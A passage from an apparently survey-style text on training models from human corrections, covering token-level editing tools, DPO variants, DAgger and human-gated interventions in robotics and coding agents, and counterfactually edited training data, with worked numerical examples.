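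Early in the project, editors often ignored the feedback and changed what they disliked. These bad edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33, so a model trained on the bad edits would learn to leave things out. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors cut text because deleting is easier than writing.

### Correcting one token at a time

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a tool that the Chinese AI company StepFun built to make editing faster. The annotator reads a response until the first wrong token and sees the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability at that point. The annotator picks a better one or, if none fits, types a replacement. The tool then deletes everything after the correction, and the model continues from there. The annotator repeats this until the response is acceptable.

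In one example, a model describing an image wrote "triangles", and the annotator picked "shapes" from the list. The model continued, but soon began to name another wrong figure. The list contained nothing suitable, so the annotator typed "trapezoid", and the model finished the response correctly. The tool saves all three versions. The last can serve as a training target, and the first two as examples of what to avoid. The tool also works on running agents, where the annotator can correct a command before the agent carries it out.

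Yang and colleagues compared the tool with two common workflows, editing a finished draft and ranking four drafts. Three annotators worked on 21 prompts that asked for image descriptions. Each prompt went through all three workflows, but no annotator saw the same prompt twice.

| | Rank four drafts | Edit a finished draft | Correct a token and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
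| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Change in perplexity | −0.83% | +36.31% | +0.86% |
| Prompts with an acceptable response | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Comparisons won, according to an AI judge | 28.6% | 54.8% | 66.7% |

Token correction took half the median time of ordinary editing, though the mean was only 27.5% lower. It was faster partly because a mistake often recurs later in a response. An editor has to find every repeat, whereas a model that continues from the corrected text usually stays consistent with it. Ranking had about the same median time but took very long on hard prompts, and on ten of the 21 prompts none of the four drafts was good enough.

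Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*).

Fresh responses from the model had a perplexity of 1.171, or a typical probability of about 0.85 per token. The edited drafts had a perplexity of 1.596, or about 0.63 per token, because the editors added wording that the model would rarely produce. Token correction gave 1.181, within the normal variation between responses. Token-corrected text is therefore close to on-policy data, meaning data that the model produces itself. In principle, training on it changes the mistake and little else. However, low perplexity does not prove quality, because a mistake to which the model assigns high probability also has low perplexity.

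The study is too small to settle how much time the tool saves. All three annotators worked for StepFun, and they tried only one kind of task with one model. The workflows also ran in different software, so the interface may account for part of the difference. The judge in the last row of the table was GPT-5.5, another language model. People who compared token-corrected responses with edited ones preferred the token-corrected ones in 54.8% of pairs, which is close to even.

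The production figures cover far more work but include no comparison. StepFun's annotators have used the tool in 25,596 sessions on images, 105,143 on audio and 1,257 on agents, and made about 388,000 corrections. In the accepted responses, the model wrote 97.0% of the tokens, and annotators picked 2.1% from the list and typed 0.9%. So the tool works at scale when mistakes are sparse. Yang and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink if a response needs a correction every few words.

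About 85% of the corrections came from the model's own list, so anchoring is a risk here too, although the study did not measure it. The tool also colours each token by its probability, and one annotator reported checking the improbable tokens first, which was faster. An annotator who works this way could miss errors that the model gave a high probability, as a loss-based detector does.

Which token counts as the "first wrong token" depends partly on the annotator. When four annotators independently corrected the same 21 responses, pairs of them chose exactly the same place only 31% of the time, or 44% if choices up to four tokens apart counted as a match. When a pair chose the same place, they agreed on the replacement 69% of the time. AI models were also unreliable at finding the first error. In a separate test, GPT-6 found the recorded first error in 24% of faulty responses, though human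 disagreement makes a high score on such a test hard to reach.

Yang and colleagues did not train a model on the corrections, so their study provides evidence about the cost and form of the data, but not about whether training on it produces a better model.

### Four ways to train on one correction

Suppose a model describes a photograph with "The dog is asleep on a red sofa", and a person changes "red" to "blue". There are at least four ways to train on this correction.

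| Method | Input to the model | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the target | The photograph | Makes the "blue" sentence more likely |
| Build a preference pair | The photograph | Makes the "blue" sentence more likely relative to the "red" one |
| Weight the corrected segment | The photograph | Does the same, but counts the changed word more than the others |
| Learn the correction | The photograph and the "red" sentence | Makes the "blue" sentence more likely as a revision |

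**Replacing the target** is ordinary supervised training on the corrected sentence, and the loss is the sum of −log *p* over all its words. If the model gives the corrected word "blue" a probability of 0.2 and each of the other seven words 0.9, the loss is 1.61 for "blue" and 0.74 for the rest together, so most of it comes from the correction. In a long text with one changed word, or in a text that the editor has rephrased throughout, most of the loss comes from words that don't correct a mistake.

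**A preference pair** uses the original as well. A common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(blue) / π₀(blue)) − log(π(red) / π₀(red))]).

Here π(blue) is the probability of the whole "blue" sentence under the model being trained, and π₀(blue) is its probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the ratios affect the loss. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises the probability of the word "blue" from 0.2 to 0.4, lowers "red" from 0.7 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 0.47 with β = 0.5.

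The six words before the correction are the same in both sentences, so their probabilities cancel out. The loss then depends only on how likely "blue" is relative to "red", so it can fall when "red" becomes less likely, even if "blue" does not become more likely.

**Weighting the corrected segment** changes how the method scores each sentence. Yu and colleagues replace the log-probability of the sentence in the DPO formula with

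(sum of log *p* over unchanged words + γ × sum of log *p* over corrected words) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of unchanged words plus γ times the number of corrected words. They set γ to 5. In the example *N* is 7 + 5 = 12, so the corrected word has 5/12 of the weight, or 42%, instead of one eighth.

**Learning the correction** means training a model to turn a flawed sentence into its corrected version. The model can then repair outputs it has not seen before, including those of other models.

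### Results after training

Yu and colleagues tested segment correction on a model that described things that were not in the picture. Annotators corrected its responses to about 1,400 prompts, changing 2.65 segments per response on average. Human judges then examined 146 responses to test prompts. The share with at least one invented detail fell from 74.7% to 55.5%.

The corrections account for only about half of that fall. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on an existing set of questions and answers about images, and this alone reduced the share to 65.1%. It did not reduce errors about which objects were present, which affected 33.6% of responses at the start, 34.3% after the question-and-answer training and 21.9% after the corrections. The extra weight on corrected segments made little difference. Plain DPO reached 57.5%, which is three more faulty responses out of 146 than the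 weighted version. This may be because shared words cancel in plain DPO, so much of the unchanged text already has no effect.

Training also seemed to require fewer corrections than rankings. The model trained on only 200 corrected responses invented details about as often as one trained on 2,200 rankings. The rankings came from another project, so the two datasets differed in more than the form of feedback.

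*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the first two training methods when people edit a writing assistant's drafts for their own use. These users may fix only what bothers them most. A model trained to reproduce a half-corrected draft also learns the remaining faults, and Misra and colleagues show mathematically that more edits of this kind may not remove the resulting error. Training on preference pairs requires only that the edited draft be better than the original, which is true even of a partial edit.

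The experiment used a language model in place of the users and measured how much this simulated user still had to change the drafts after training. The scores below are for summaries and show the number of changes relative to the length of the draft.

| Training method | Trained on thorough edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Replace the target | 0.54 | 0.93 |
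| Preference pair (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

As the theory predicts, replacing the target helped when edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. But with thorough edits, training on preference pairs made the model worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions before scoring. Using both losses worked far better on summaries but was less reliable on emails, where preference pairs alone did slightly better with thorough edits and much better with partial ones. The edits came from a simulated user, and real users may edit less consistently.

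A model learning to make corrections can score well by copying the flawed text. In the sofa example, a model that returns the sentence unchanged gets seven of eight words right. Wang and colleagues found that their editing model often returned the original response, although no human editor had done so. To discourage this, they trained it on preference pairs in which the rejected version was either an unchanged copy or a bad edit.

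Guo (2021), in *Learning From How Humans Correct*, corrected labels in a dataset of 2,040,000 examples for a company's text classifier. The first model's predictions differed from the stored labels on 300,000 examples, and annotators relabelled these while seeing both. A second model, trained on the corrected data, raised test accuracy from 83.3% to 91.7%. A third model, which also received the first model's prediction as input so that it could learn which predictions people tend to overrule, reached 92.5%.

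Annotators can replace correct labels with wrong ones, especially when they see a wrong prediction on the screen, so Guo is too optimistic in arguing that the worst outcome of relabelling is that the old label stays. The test labels went through the same process as the training labels, so a model scores higher on the test if it learns the annotators' mistakes. The figures are also inconsistent. The first model disagreed with 5,880 of the 40,000 test labels, and only those were rechecked, so its accuracy should be at least 85.3%.

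In a separate human check of 5,000 examples, the three models scored 88.0%, 97.2% and 97.7%. Relabelling again produced a large gain, while the extra input added 0.5 percentage points, or about 25 examples.

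## Correcting a model in the situations it reaches

A mistake by a robot changes its next input, as does a wrong command by a language model that repairs a program over many turns, whereas a classifier that mislabels one forum comment still receives the same next comment. Researchers call a model that chooses a sequence of actions a policy, and they usually call its oracle the expert.

The simplest way to train a policy is behavioural cloning, which means training it to copy recordings of an expert doing the task. Each recorded moment is a labelled example, with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the label. This method needs no corrections, but the data contain only situations that a competent expert gets into.

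### How small errors compound

Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, who almost always stays near the middle of the lane. The trained policy copies the driver almost perfectly but steers slightly too far to the left. After a few seconds, the car is closer to the edge than the driver ever was. The policy has no examples of steering back from there, so it makes a larger mistake, which takes the car further out. More recordings of the same driver add little, because a good driver rarely needs to recover.

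The worst case is easy to calculate. Let a task have *T* steps, and let the policy have a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, as long as it is in a situation the expert would also reach. Each bad step costs 1. In the worst case, a single mistake leaves the policy somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step is bad too. A mistake at the first step then costs *T*, a mistake at the second costs *T* − 1, and so on, so the expected cost is at most

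ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which is of the order *T*²ε. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, *T*²ε is 10 bad steps, or about 5 if one keeps the factor of a half. A policy that recovered immediately from every mistake would have an expected cost of *T*ε, or 0.1. The gap widens with longer tasks, because doubling *T* quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second.

### The DAgger algorithm

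Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger. It lets the policy get into trouble and then asks the expert what to do there. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, restate the method, which runs as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the task again. At each step, carry out the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise.
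3. Record every situation that comes up.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these situations, even where the policy's action was the one carried out.
5. Add the situations and the expert's answers to the dataset, and keep all the older data.
6. Train a new policy on the whole dataset.
7. Lower β and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in tests.

In the car example, the policy drifts towards the edge in step 2, and the driver answers "steer right" in step 4. The next policy is trained on this example as well as the old ones from the middle of the lane, so it learns to recover at the edge without getting worse at ordinary driving. As β falls, a growing share of the data is on-policy.

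This reduces the worst-case error from the order of *T*²ε to the order of *T*ε, because ε now measures mistakes in the situations the policy reaches, so a first mistake no longer takes the policy outside the range where ε applies. Over *T* steps, the policy makes about *T*ε mistakes. If each mistake adds at most *u* to the error before the expert could have recovered, the total is at most about *uT*ε. With *u* = 1, this gives the 0.1 from the example.

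The result assumes that mistakes are recoverable. If one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears. The result also assumes that the policy can learn the expert's answers in all the situations it reaches. This is harder than copying ordinary driving, so the two values of ε need not be equal. If the second were 0.02 instead of 0.001, the expected cost would be 2 rather than 0.1, which is still below 10.

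The expert's answers must also be good in every situation. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) consider this unrealistic for people. A driver can confidently give the right action in familiar traffic, but DAgger also requires answers for emergencies that a half-trained policy has created, where the driver may not know what to do.

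### Why people need to be in control

DAgger has a more practical problem with human experts. If β is 0, the driver turns the wheel and the computer records the angle, but the car follows the policy. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues, based partly on work by Laskey and colleagues (2017), that people cannot act well without feedback from the machine they are controlling. A driver who turns the wheel slightly and sees no response will probably turn it further, and the angle recorded as the label will then be too large.

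Raising β does not solve this, because control then switches between the driver and the policy at random. To the driver, this feels like a delay in the steering. Kelly and colleagues compare it to flying an aircraft whose control system alters the pilot's inputs. Pilots who notice that they have lost authority in such aircraft tend to overcorrect. These errors are systematic because they recur whenever the machine fails to respond.

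Human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, lets the person decide when to intervene. The policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the actions from these interventions go into the dataset, and the policy trains again on the whole dataset.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the policy had to weave between parked cars. All the policies started from 10,000 demonstrated actions, then received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds. DAgger's β had fallen from 0.85 to about 0.44 by the fifth round, so the person had less and less control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that this loss of control made the labels worse, but they did not measure label quality separately.

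Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles, driving about a kilometre with each method. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. As they acknowledge, a kilometre is too short to draw conclusions from a difference between one collision and none, but the cloned policy's six departures from the road fit the account of compounding errors.

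HG-DAgger gets better labels than DAgger, but only for situations that arise after the person has noticed danger. It misses the early, harmless-looking moments when a mistake begins, which DAgger labels along with every other situation the policy reaches. The policy may therefore learn to recover from a problem without learning to avoid it. HG-DAgger is also unsuitable where people cannot recognise danger quickly enough to react.

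### Deciding when to ask for help

A person watching for danger must watch all the time, which uses up a correction budget even when nothing goes wrong. The alternative is to have the system request help. One way is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much their proposed actions differ, since large differences suggest that the situation is unfamiliar. EnsembleDAgger lets the policy act only while this difference stays below a threshold, but it doesn't provide a way to choose the threshold.

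Kelly and colleagues set the threshold by recording the doubt each time the person intervenes and averaging the last quarter of the values, which come from the most advanced policies. In simulation, cars that started in situations where doubt was below the threshold had about one-twelfth as many collisions per metre as cars that started above it, and left the road about one-twentieth as often. Doubt therefore predicted danger well, although the experiment used it only to assess the finished policy.

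In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque and colleagues, 2021), the owner sets how often the robot should ask for help. The robot asks when a situation is unfamiliar or when its estimated chance of success is low, and the method adjusts both cut-offs to keep requests close to the set rate.

Sekhari and colleagues developed a method with mathematical limits on both the number of questions and the resulting errors. It triggers a question only when the gap between the scores of the policy's two best actions is small relative to the remaining uncertainty in those scores. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, it learned more slowly than DAgger but needed far fewer questions. Like the detectors that look for wrong labels, all these methods miss confident errors, because a policy that is confidently wrong triggers no questions.

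### A stronger model as the expert

DAgger needs a very large number of answers, and Li and colleagues get them from a language model. Their policies, or students, are models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that repair software. On each turn, a student can search files, run commands or edit code. The expert is a model with 30 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do in its place. With five rounds of 512 tasks and up to 100 turns per task, the expert could answer up to 256,000 times.

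Under the mixing rule, the expert proposes an action on every turn, and that action becomes the training label. The system then carries out the expert's action with probability β and the student's own action otherwise. β is 1.0 in the first of the five rounds, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the rest. Unlike the token-level corrections made by people, each label covers a whole turn, and the expert supplies one whether or not the student has made a mistake.

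Li and colleagues compared this with four other ways of training:

- reinforcement learning, in which the student tries tasks itself and learns only from whether the repaired program passes its tests;
- copying 684 successful runs by the expert, which is behavioural cloning;
- on-policy distillation, in which the student does the whole task alone and training moves its token probabilities towards the expert's;
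- a variant of their own method in which the student works alone up to a random turn and the expert then finishes the task.

They tested all of them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, using 466 of its 500 tasks because the rest failed to build.

| Training | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
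| Copying the expert's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The students trained with DAgger solved 17 or 18 more tasks than those trained with on-policy distillation. On 100 held-out tasks from the collection used for training, the advantage was only one task for the smaller student and three for the larger. Reinforcement learning used a separate set of only 293 tasks, so its low score is weak evidence about the method in general.

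Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rated the benchmark "Flawed". In February, OpenAI had reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The percentages in the table are therefore poor measures of how much software the models can repair. The order of the methods is more reliable, since all the students were scored with the same tests.

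To check for drift directly, Li and colleagues also let the smaller student work alone and measured how much its token probabilities differed from the expert's in the situations it reached. For the student that copied the expert's runs, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 with further training. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This would be expected if copying leaves the student unprepared for its own mistakes, though overfitting to a few hundred runs could have a similar effect.

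The experiment is a mild version of DAgger, because the student never carries out more than about 40% of the turns. It takes five particular turns in a row only about 1% of the time, whereas in the final test it takes every turn. Li and colleagues limited the student's share deliberately, because early students that work alone often ruin a task within a few turns, leaving the expert to give answers in situations where the task can no longer be saved. On-policy distillation has this problem, and with about 3,000 training samples it scored 13% on a 100-task subset of the benchmark, compared with 20% for DAgger.

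### How good human interventions are

HG-DAgger assumes that people act well once they have control. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight people who had operated robots before. Each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, watching two camera views and able to take over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single steps from one situation to the next), and people were in control for about 40,000 of them.

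To judge these actions, the researchers trained a reference policy and a value function for each task. The value function estimates how close a situation is to success. Participants stepped in when the estimated value had stopped rising or had begun to fall over the preceding steps. They did not seem to react to single bad actions. The robot's latest action was about as good, relative to the best one, just before an intervention as at other times.

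People often chose poor actions when they took over from the robot. After an action during an intervention, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30.1% of the interventions, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

Depending on the participant, the human action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. In the rest, copying the person would, by this measure, make the policy worse or leave it no better. The participants took over in difficult situations, and they may also have been pursuing a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side. The exact figures call for some caution, because the reference values are estimates and could be unreliable in situations the reference policy rarely reached.

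These findings also matter for experiments that use simulated supervisors. Researchers often program the supervisor to intervene whenever the robot's current action is bad. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead built one that was likely to intervene when the robot had made too little progress over the last nine steps, and that took its imperfect corrections from a half-trained policy. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with this supervisor as with four real people. With a supervisor that reacted to single bad actions, the ranking was different, and HG-DAgger looked better than it did with people.

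The new rule is still a crude model of a person. On data it had not been fitted to, it flagged 60.6% of the moments when a human was in control, but a human was in control at only 17.5% of the moments it flagged. Matching one ranking of six methods is encouraging but does not show that the rule would rank other methods correctly.

### Using interventions as hints

If interventions are unreliable, a robot can learn by trying them out instead of simply copying them. Q-OIL does this with reinforcement learning. The robot receives a reward when it completes the task and a small bonus for each action the person takes. The bonus makes the robot more likely to try the person's actions, and the task reward determines whether it keeps using them.

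Many reinforcement-learning methods use a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The critic learns from a target equal to the immediate reward plus γ times its own estimate for the next step, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. This passes value backwards, so an early action gets credit for a later success. A bonus for interventions would pass backwards in the same way, to the step before the intervention, when the robot was usually failing. The robot would learn that getting stuck is worthwhile because a person then steps in.

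Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, whose targets are

task critic: *r* + γ × (task critic's estimate for the next step),

optimistic critic: *r* + bonus + γ × (task critic's estimate for the next step).

Here *r* is the task reward, and the bonus is zero unless the person acted. The policy learns from the optimistic critic, but both targets use the task critic to estimate future reward, and the task critic never includes a bonus. The bonus therefore affects the estimated value of the person's action but not of the actions before it.

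Take a robot arm that can grasp an object carefully or carelessly. A careful grasp has a value of 0.60. A careless one gets the arm stuck, and the person's correction from there has a value of 0.50. With a bonus of 0.2, γ = 0.99 and no immediate task reward, the estimates are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Action | One critic with the bonus | Task critic | Optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
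| Careful grasp | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careless grasp that gets the arm stuck | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The person's correction once it is stuck | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With one critic, the careless grasp scores 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.69, which is higher than the careful grasp. With two critics, the robot prefers the careful grasp but still has a reason to try the correction if it gets stuck. In simulated experiments, success with two critics hardly changed when the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas a single critic did worse as the bonus grew. The bonus also loses influence during training because the robot needs fewer interventions as it improves, so interventions make up a smaller share of the data.

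When four real people supervised simulated robots, Q-OIL did better than HG-DAgger and the other methods it was compared with. On a physical two-armed robot, it put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while reinforcement learning with copied interventions never did. Q-OIL also needed 17 interventions during training, compared with 36 for the reinforcement learning method. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other method in three. These differences are large but come from very few training runs.

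Q-OIL's advantage depends on the quality of the interventions. HG-DAgger, which copies the interventions, was competitive with Q-OIL when a simulated supervisor always succeeded at the task, but its performance fell more than Q-OIL's as the supervisor got worse. Copying may therefore be enough when the interventions come from a skilled operator with good controls.

### Separating good segments from bad ones

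Good interventions are particularly hard with humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), a study led by XPENG Robotics, operators controlled a humanoid's whole body and hands through motion capture while watching through a virtual-reality headset. When an operator took over, their posture did not quite match the robot's, and they had no sense of touch. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the hand back before making progress. *ROVE* calls this hesitant period the adaptation stage and the useful part that follows the recovery stage.

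Copying everything in the human corrections made the policy worse on both tasks, wiping marks off a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger did worse than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robots often hesitated as the operators had.

ROVE trains a critic to distinguish the stages. The penalty is 1 point for each step, 500 for a failed attempt, and 500 at the end of the adaptation stage. Without the last penalty, the critic would give credit for the eventual success to everything before it, including the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling. The penalty removes most of that credit. Q-OIL's second critic serves a similar purpose by keeping the reward for a rescue from reaching the actions that made it necessary.

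The critic also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose that half the attempts from some situation end with a score of −100 and half with −500. The ordinary average is −300, but if underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the critic's estimate is −140. This is closer to what a good recovery could achieve from there, and ROVE needs such an estimate because many of the recorded recoveries are poor.

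The critic then scores each short segment by how much better it went than expected. The top 30% get a positive mark and the rest get a negative one. The robot's policy trains on all the segments with their marks attached, and at run time the system steers it towards the kind of actions marked positive. Using the same critic to delete the poor segments and training the policy to copy the rest worked less well on average, so showing the policy what to avoid seems to help somewhat.

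Over three rounds of interventions and retraining, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task (9 to 16 of 20 attempts) and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task (17 to 26 of 30). Moving the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to the moment of takeover reduced success on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, with the other settings equal. The difference is only three attempts, but it supports the view that the first moments of an intervention are poor training data.

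### Noisy demonstrations and repeated questions

The interventions in these experiments came while the policy was learning, so each new policy's behavior could show where it still needed help. Sekhari and colleagues proved that without this interaction, learning from an expert who makes random errors can take far more demonstrations. They constructed tasks of *H* steps in which the number of demonstrations needed by any method that learns only from recordings grows in proportion to 2 to the power *H*. This happens even though, at every step reached by following the best actions, the expert is clearly more likely to choose the best action than any other.

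An expert's errors can make demonstrations uninformative. Suppose that each step offers two actions, the expert chooses the right one 62.5% of the time, and any wrong choice leads to a dead end. Only about one in 12,000 demonstrations of 20 steps would then be free of errors. Almost none would reach the last steps, so the demonstrations would contain very little information about what to do there.

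A learner that can ask the expert questions has a much easier task. At the first step, it can ask 101 times what to do and take the majority answer, which will be right about 99.5% of the time. It can then take that action and ask about the second step. After about 2,000 questions, it has a roughly 90% chance of knowing all 20 right actions. Because the learner moves through the task by its own choices, the expert's errors affect the answers but no longer determine which situations come up.

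The result also covers methods in which the learner starts a task and the noisy expert finishes it, since the expert's errors determine which situations the task reaches after the handover. An intervention in which a person finishes the task has the same structure. But the theorem describes a worst case, and in many real tasks a person can recover from a wrong action, so their demonstrations remain useful.

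Asking the expert the same question repeatedly helps because the expert's errors in this model are random, as with repeated labels for a classifier. Sekhari and colleagues define the target as the action the expert is most likely to choose. If a driver usually brakes too late, braking too late becomes the target, and asking more times won't correct it.

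## Correcting shortcuts and rare failures

A model can learn the wrong rule from data in which every label is right. If most comments in the forum's football section are insults aimed at the referee, a classifier trained on them may treat the word "referee" as a sign of an insult and flag a harmless rules question that mentions the referee. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut or a spurious feature, because it goes with the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Relabelling cannot help, since the labels are already right. Someone has to add examples in which the shortcut doesn't match the answer, such as harmless comments that contain the word "referee".

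Rare failures also call for new examples. Interventions correct what goes wrong while a person is watching, but nobody will watch long enough to see a failure that happens once in 30,000 outputs, so people have to provoke it.

### Reversing the label with a small edit

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowdworkers edit film reviews labelled positive or negative so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Both the original and edited reviews were used for training. The name "counterfactually augmented data" refers to the edited reviews, which are roughly what the reviewers would have written if they had held the opposite opinion.

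In one pair, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became "one of the wildest ever scenes", and the rating rose from 3 stars to 8. Nothing else changed, so the word "sports" appears once with a negative label and once with a positive one, and the pair does not teach a model to associate it with either.

Over a whole dataset, such pairs cancel many correlations. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Workers left these words alone when they reversed a review. With invented counts, the effect looks like this:

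| Word | Original reviews | Rewritten copies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| horror | 70 negative, 30 positive | 30 negative, 70 positive | 100 negative, 100 positive |
| worst | 50 negative, 5 positive | 5 negative, 0 positive | 55 negative, 5 positive |

"Horror" no longer predicts anything, while "worst" still does, because workers removed it from the negative reviews.

A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on rewritten ones, which is no better than guessing. Trained on both versions, it scored 83.7% and 87.3%. BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text, depended less on shortcuts. Training it on both versions raised its scores from 87.4% to 88.5% on original reviews and from 82.2% to 95.1% on rewritten ones.

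The same process produced the rewritten test and training reviews, so part of that gain may come from classifiers learning the workers' habits. Tests on unfamiliar text are better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on the original and rewritten reviews together, and compared them with the same classifiers trained on an equal number of ordinary reviews. When tested on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, the classifiers trained with rewrites did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 4.1 on Yelp and 3.6 on the tweets.

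These comparisons match the number of examples but not the labor needed to produce them. In pilot tests a rewrite took about five minutes, so 1,707 rewrites would take about 140 hours, whereas the ordinary reviews already had labels.

### Missing gains on a second task

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton also collected edits for natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether those edits helped on unfamiliar text. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three datasets: 1,700 original sentence pairs, the same pairs plus about 6,600 edited versions, and 8,300 unedited pairs.

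On sentence pairs from other kinds of writing, models trained on the edited data did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than those trained on the 8,300 ordinary pairs. One likely reason is that an edited sentence repeats most of the original, which makes the edited dataset less varied. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary dataset of the same size.

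One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged but may mislead a model that associates "not" with contradiction. The model trained on edited data did worse on this test than either of the others, including the one trained on only 1,700 pairs. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened a shortcut already in the original data.

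### Edits that leave something out

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis is that the two children near the lady are eating something, and a worker makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The worker could also have changed "two" to "three". But "two" appears in both versions, once with each label, so the pair makes the number of children look as irrelevant as "horror" did in the film reviews.

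A simplified version of their linear model shows how this happens. Let the label be +1 or −1, and suppose each of three features has the same sign as the label on average in the original data. Two of the features, the verb and the number, are relevant, and the third is a shortcut. An edit reverses the label and the verb and leaves the other two features unchanged.

| | Label | Verb | Number | Shortcut |
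|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Edited copy | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average of label × feature | | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear model fitted to both rows gives zero weight to the shortcut, as intended, but also to the number. Joshi and He prove that if the edited features carry too little of the relevant information, the model makes larger errors on new data than one trained without edits.

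To test this on real edits, they sorted workers' changes by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared the result with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The figures below show accuracy on test pairs that workers had edited in different ways.

| How workers edited the test pairs | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on inserted words | Trained on replaced phrases |
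|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.9% | 79.3% | 76.4% |
| Replaced single words | 75.2% | 67.8% | 77.1% |
| Changed a number or quantity | 74.4% | 66.3% | 71.3% |
| Added or removed a negation | 69.3% | 55.0% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered it on negations by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases did less damage, probably because that category is broad. Accuracy on unfamiliar text rose when Joshi and He mixed more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples.

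Larger collections of edits still lacked enough variety. On unfamiliar text, training on edited data worked better than training on ordinary data up to about 2,000 examples, and worse beyond that. The edits also helped the better model less. BERT scored 60.2% with them and 59.7% without, which is within the normal variation between runs, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with them and 73.8% without. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text, and may already have learned what the edits could add. Current language models are pretrained on far more text still, so they might gain even less, but two models from 2018 and 2019 are weak evidence of a trend.

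Incomplete editing is a form of oracle error, even if every label in the edited data is correct. A worker who makes the smallest possible edit labels the new text and also indicates which words determine that label. If other words matter too, the indication is incomplete, and checking the labels will not reveal the omission. The error is systematic because many workers find the same kinds of edit easy, such as inserting "not" to create a contradiction. Collecting more edits from the same workers therefore repeats the omission.

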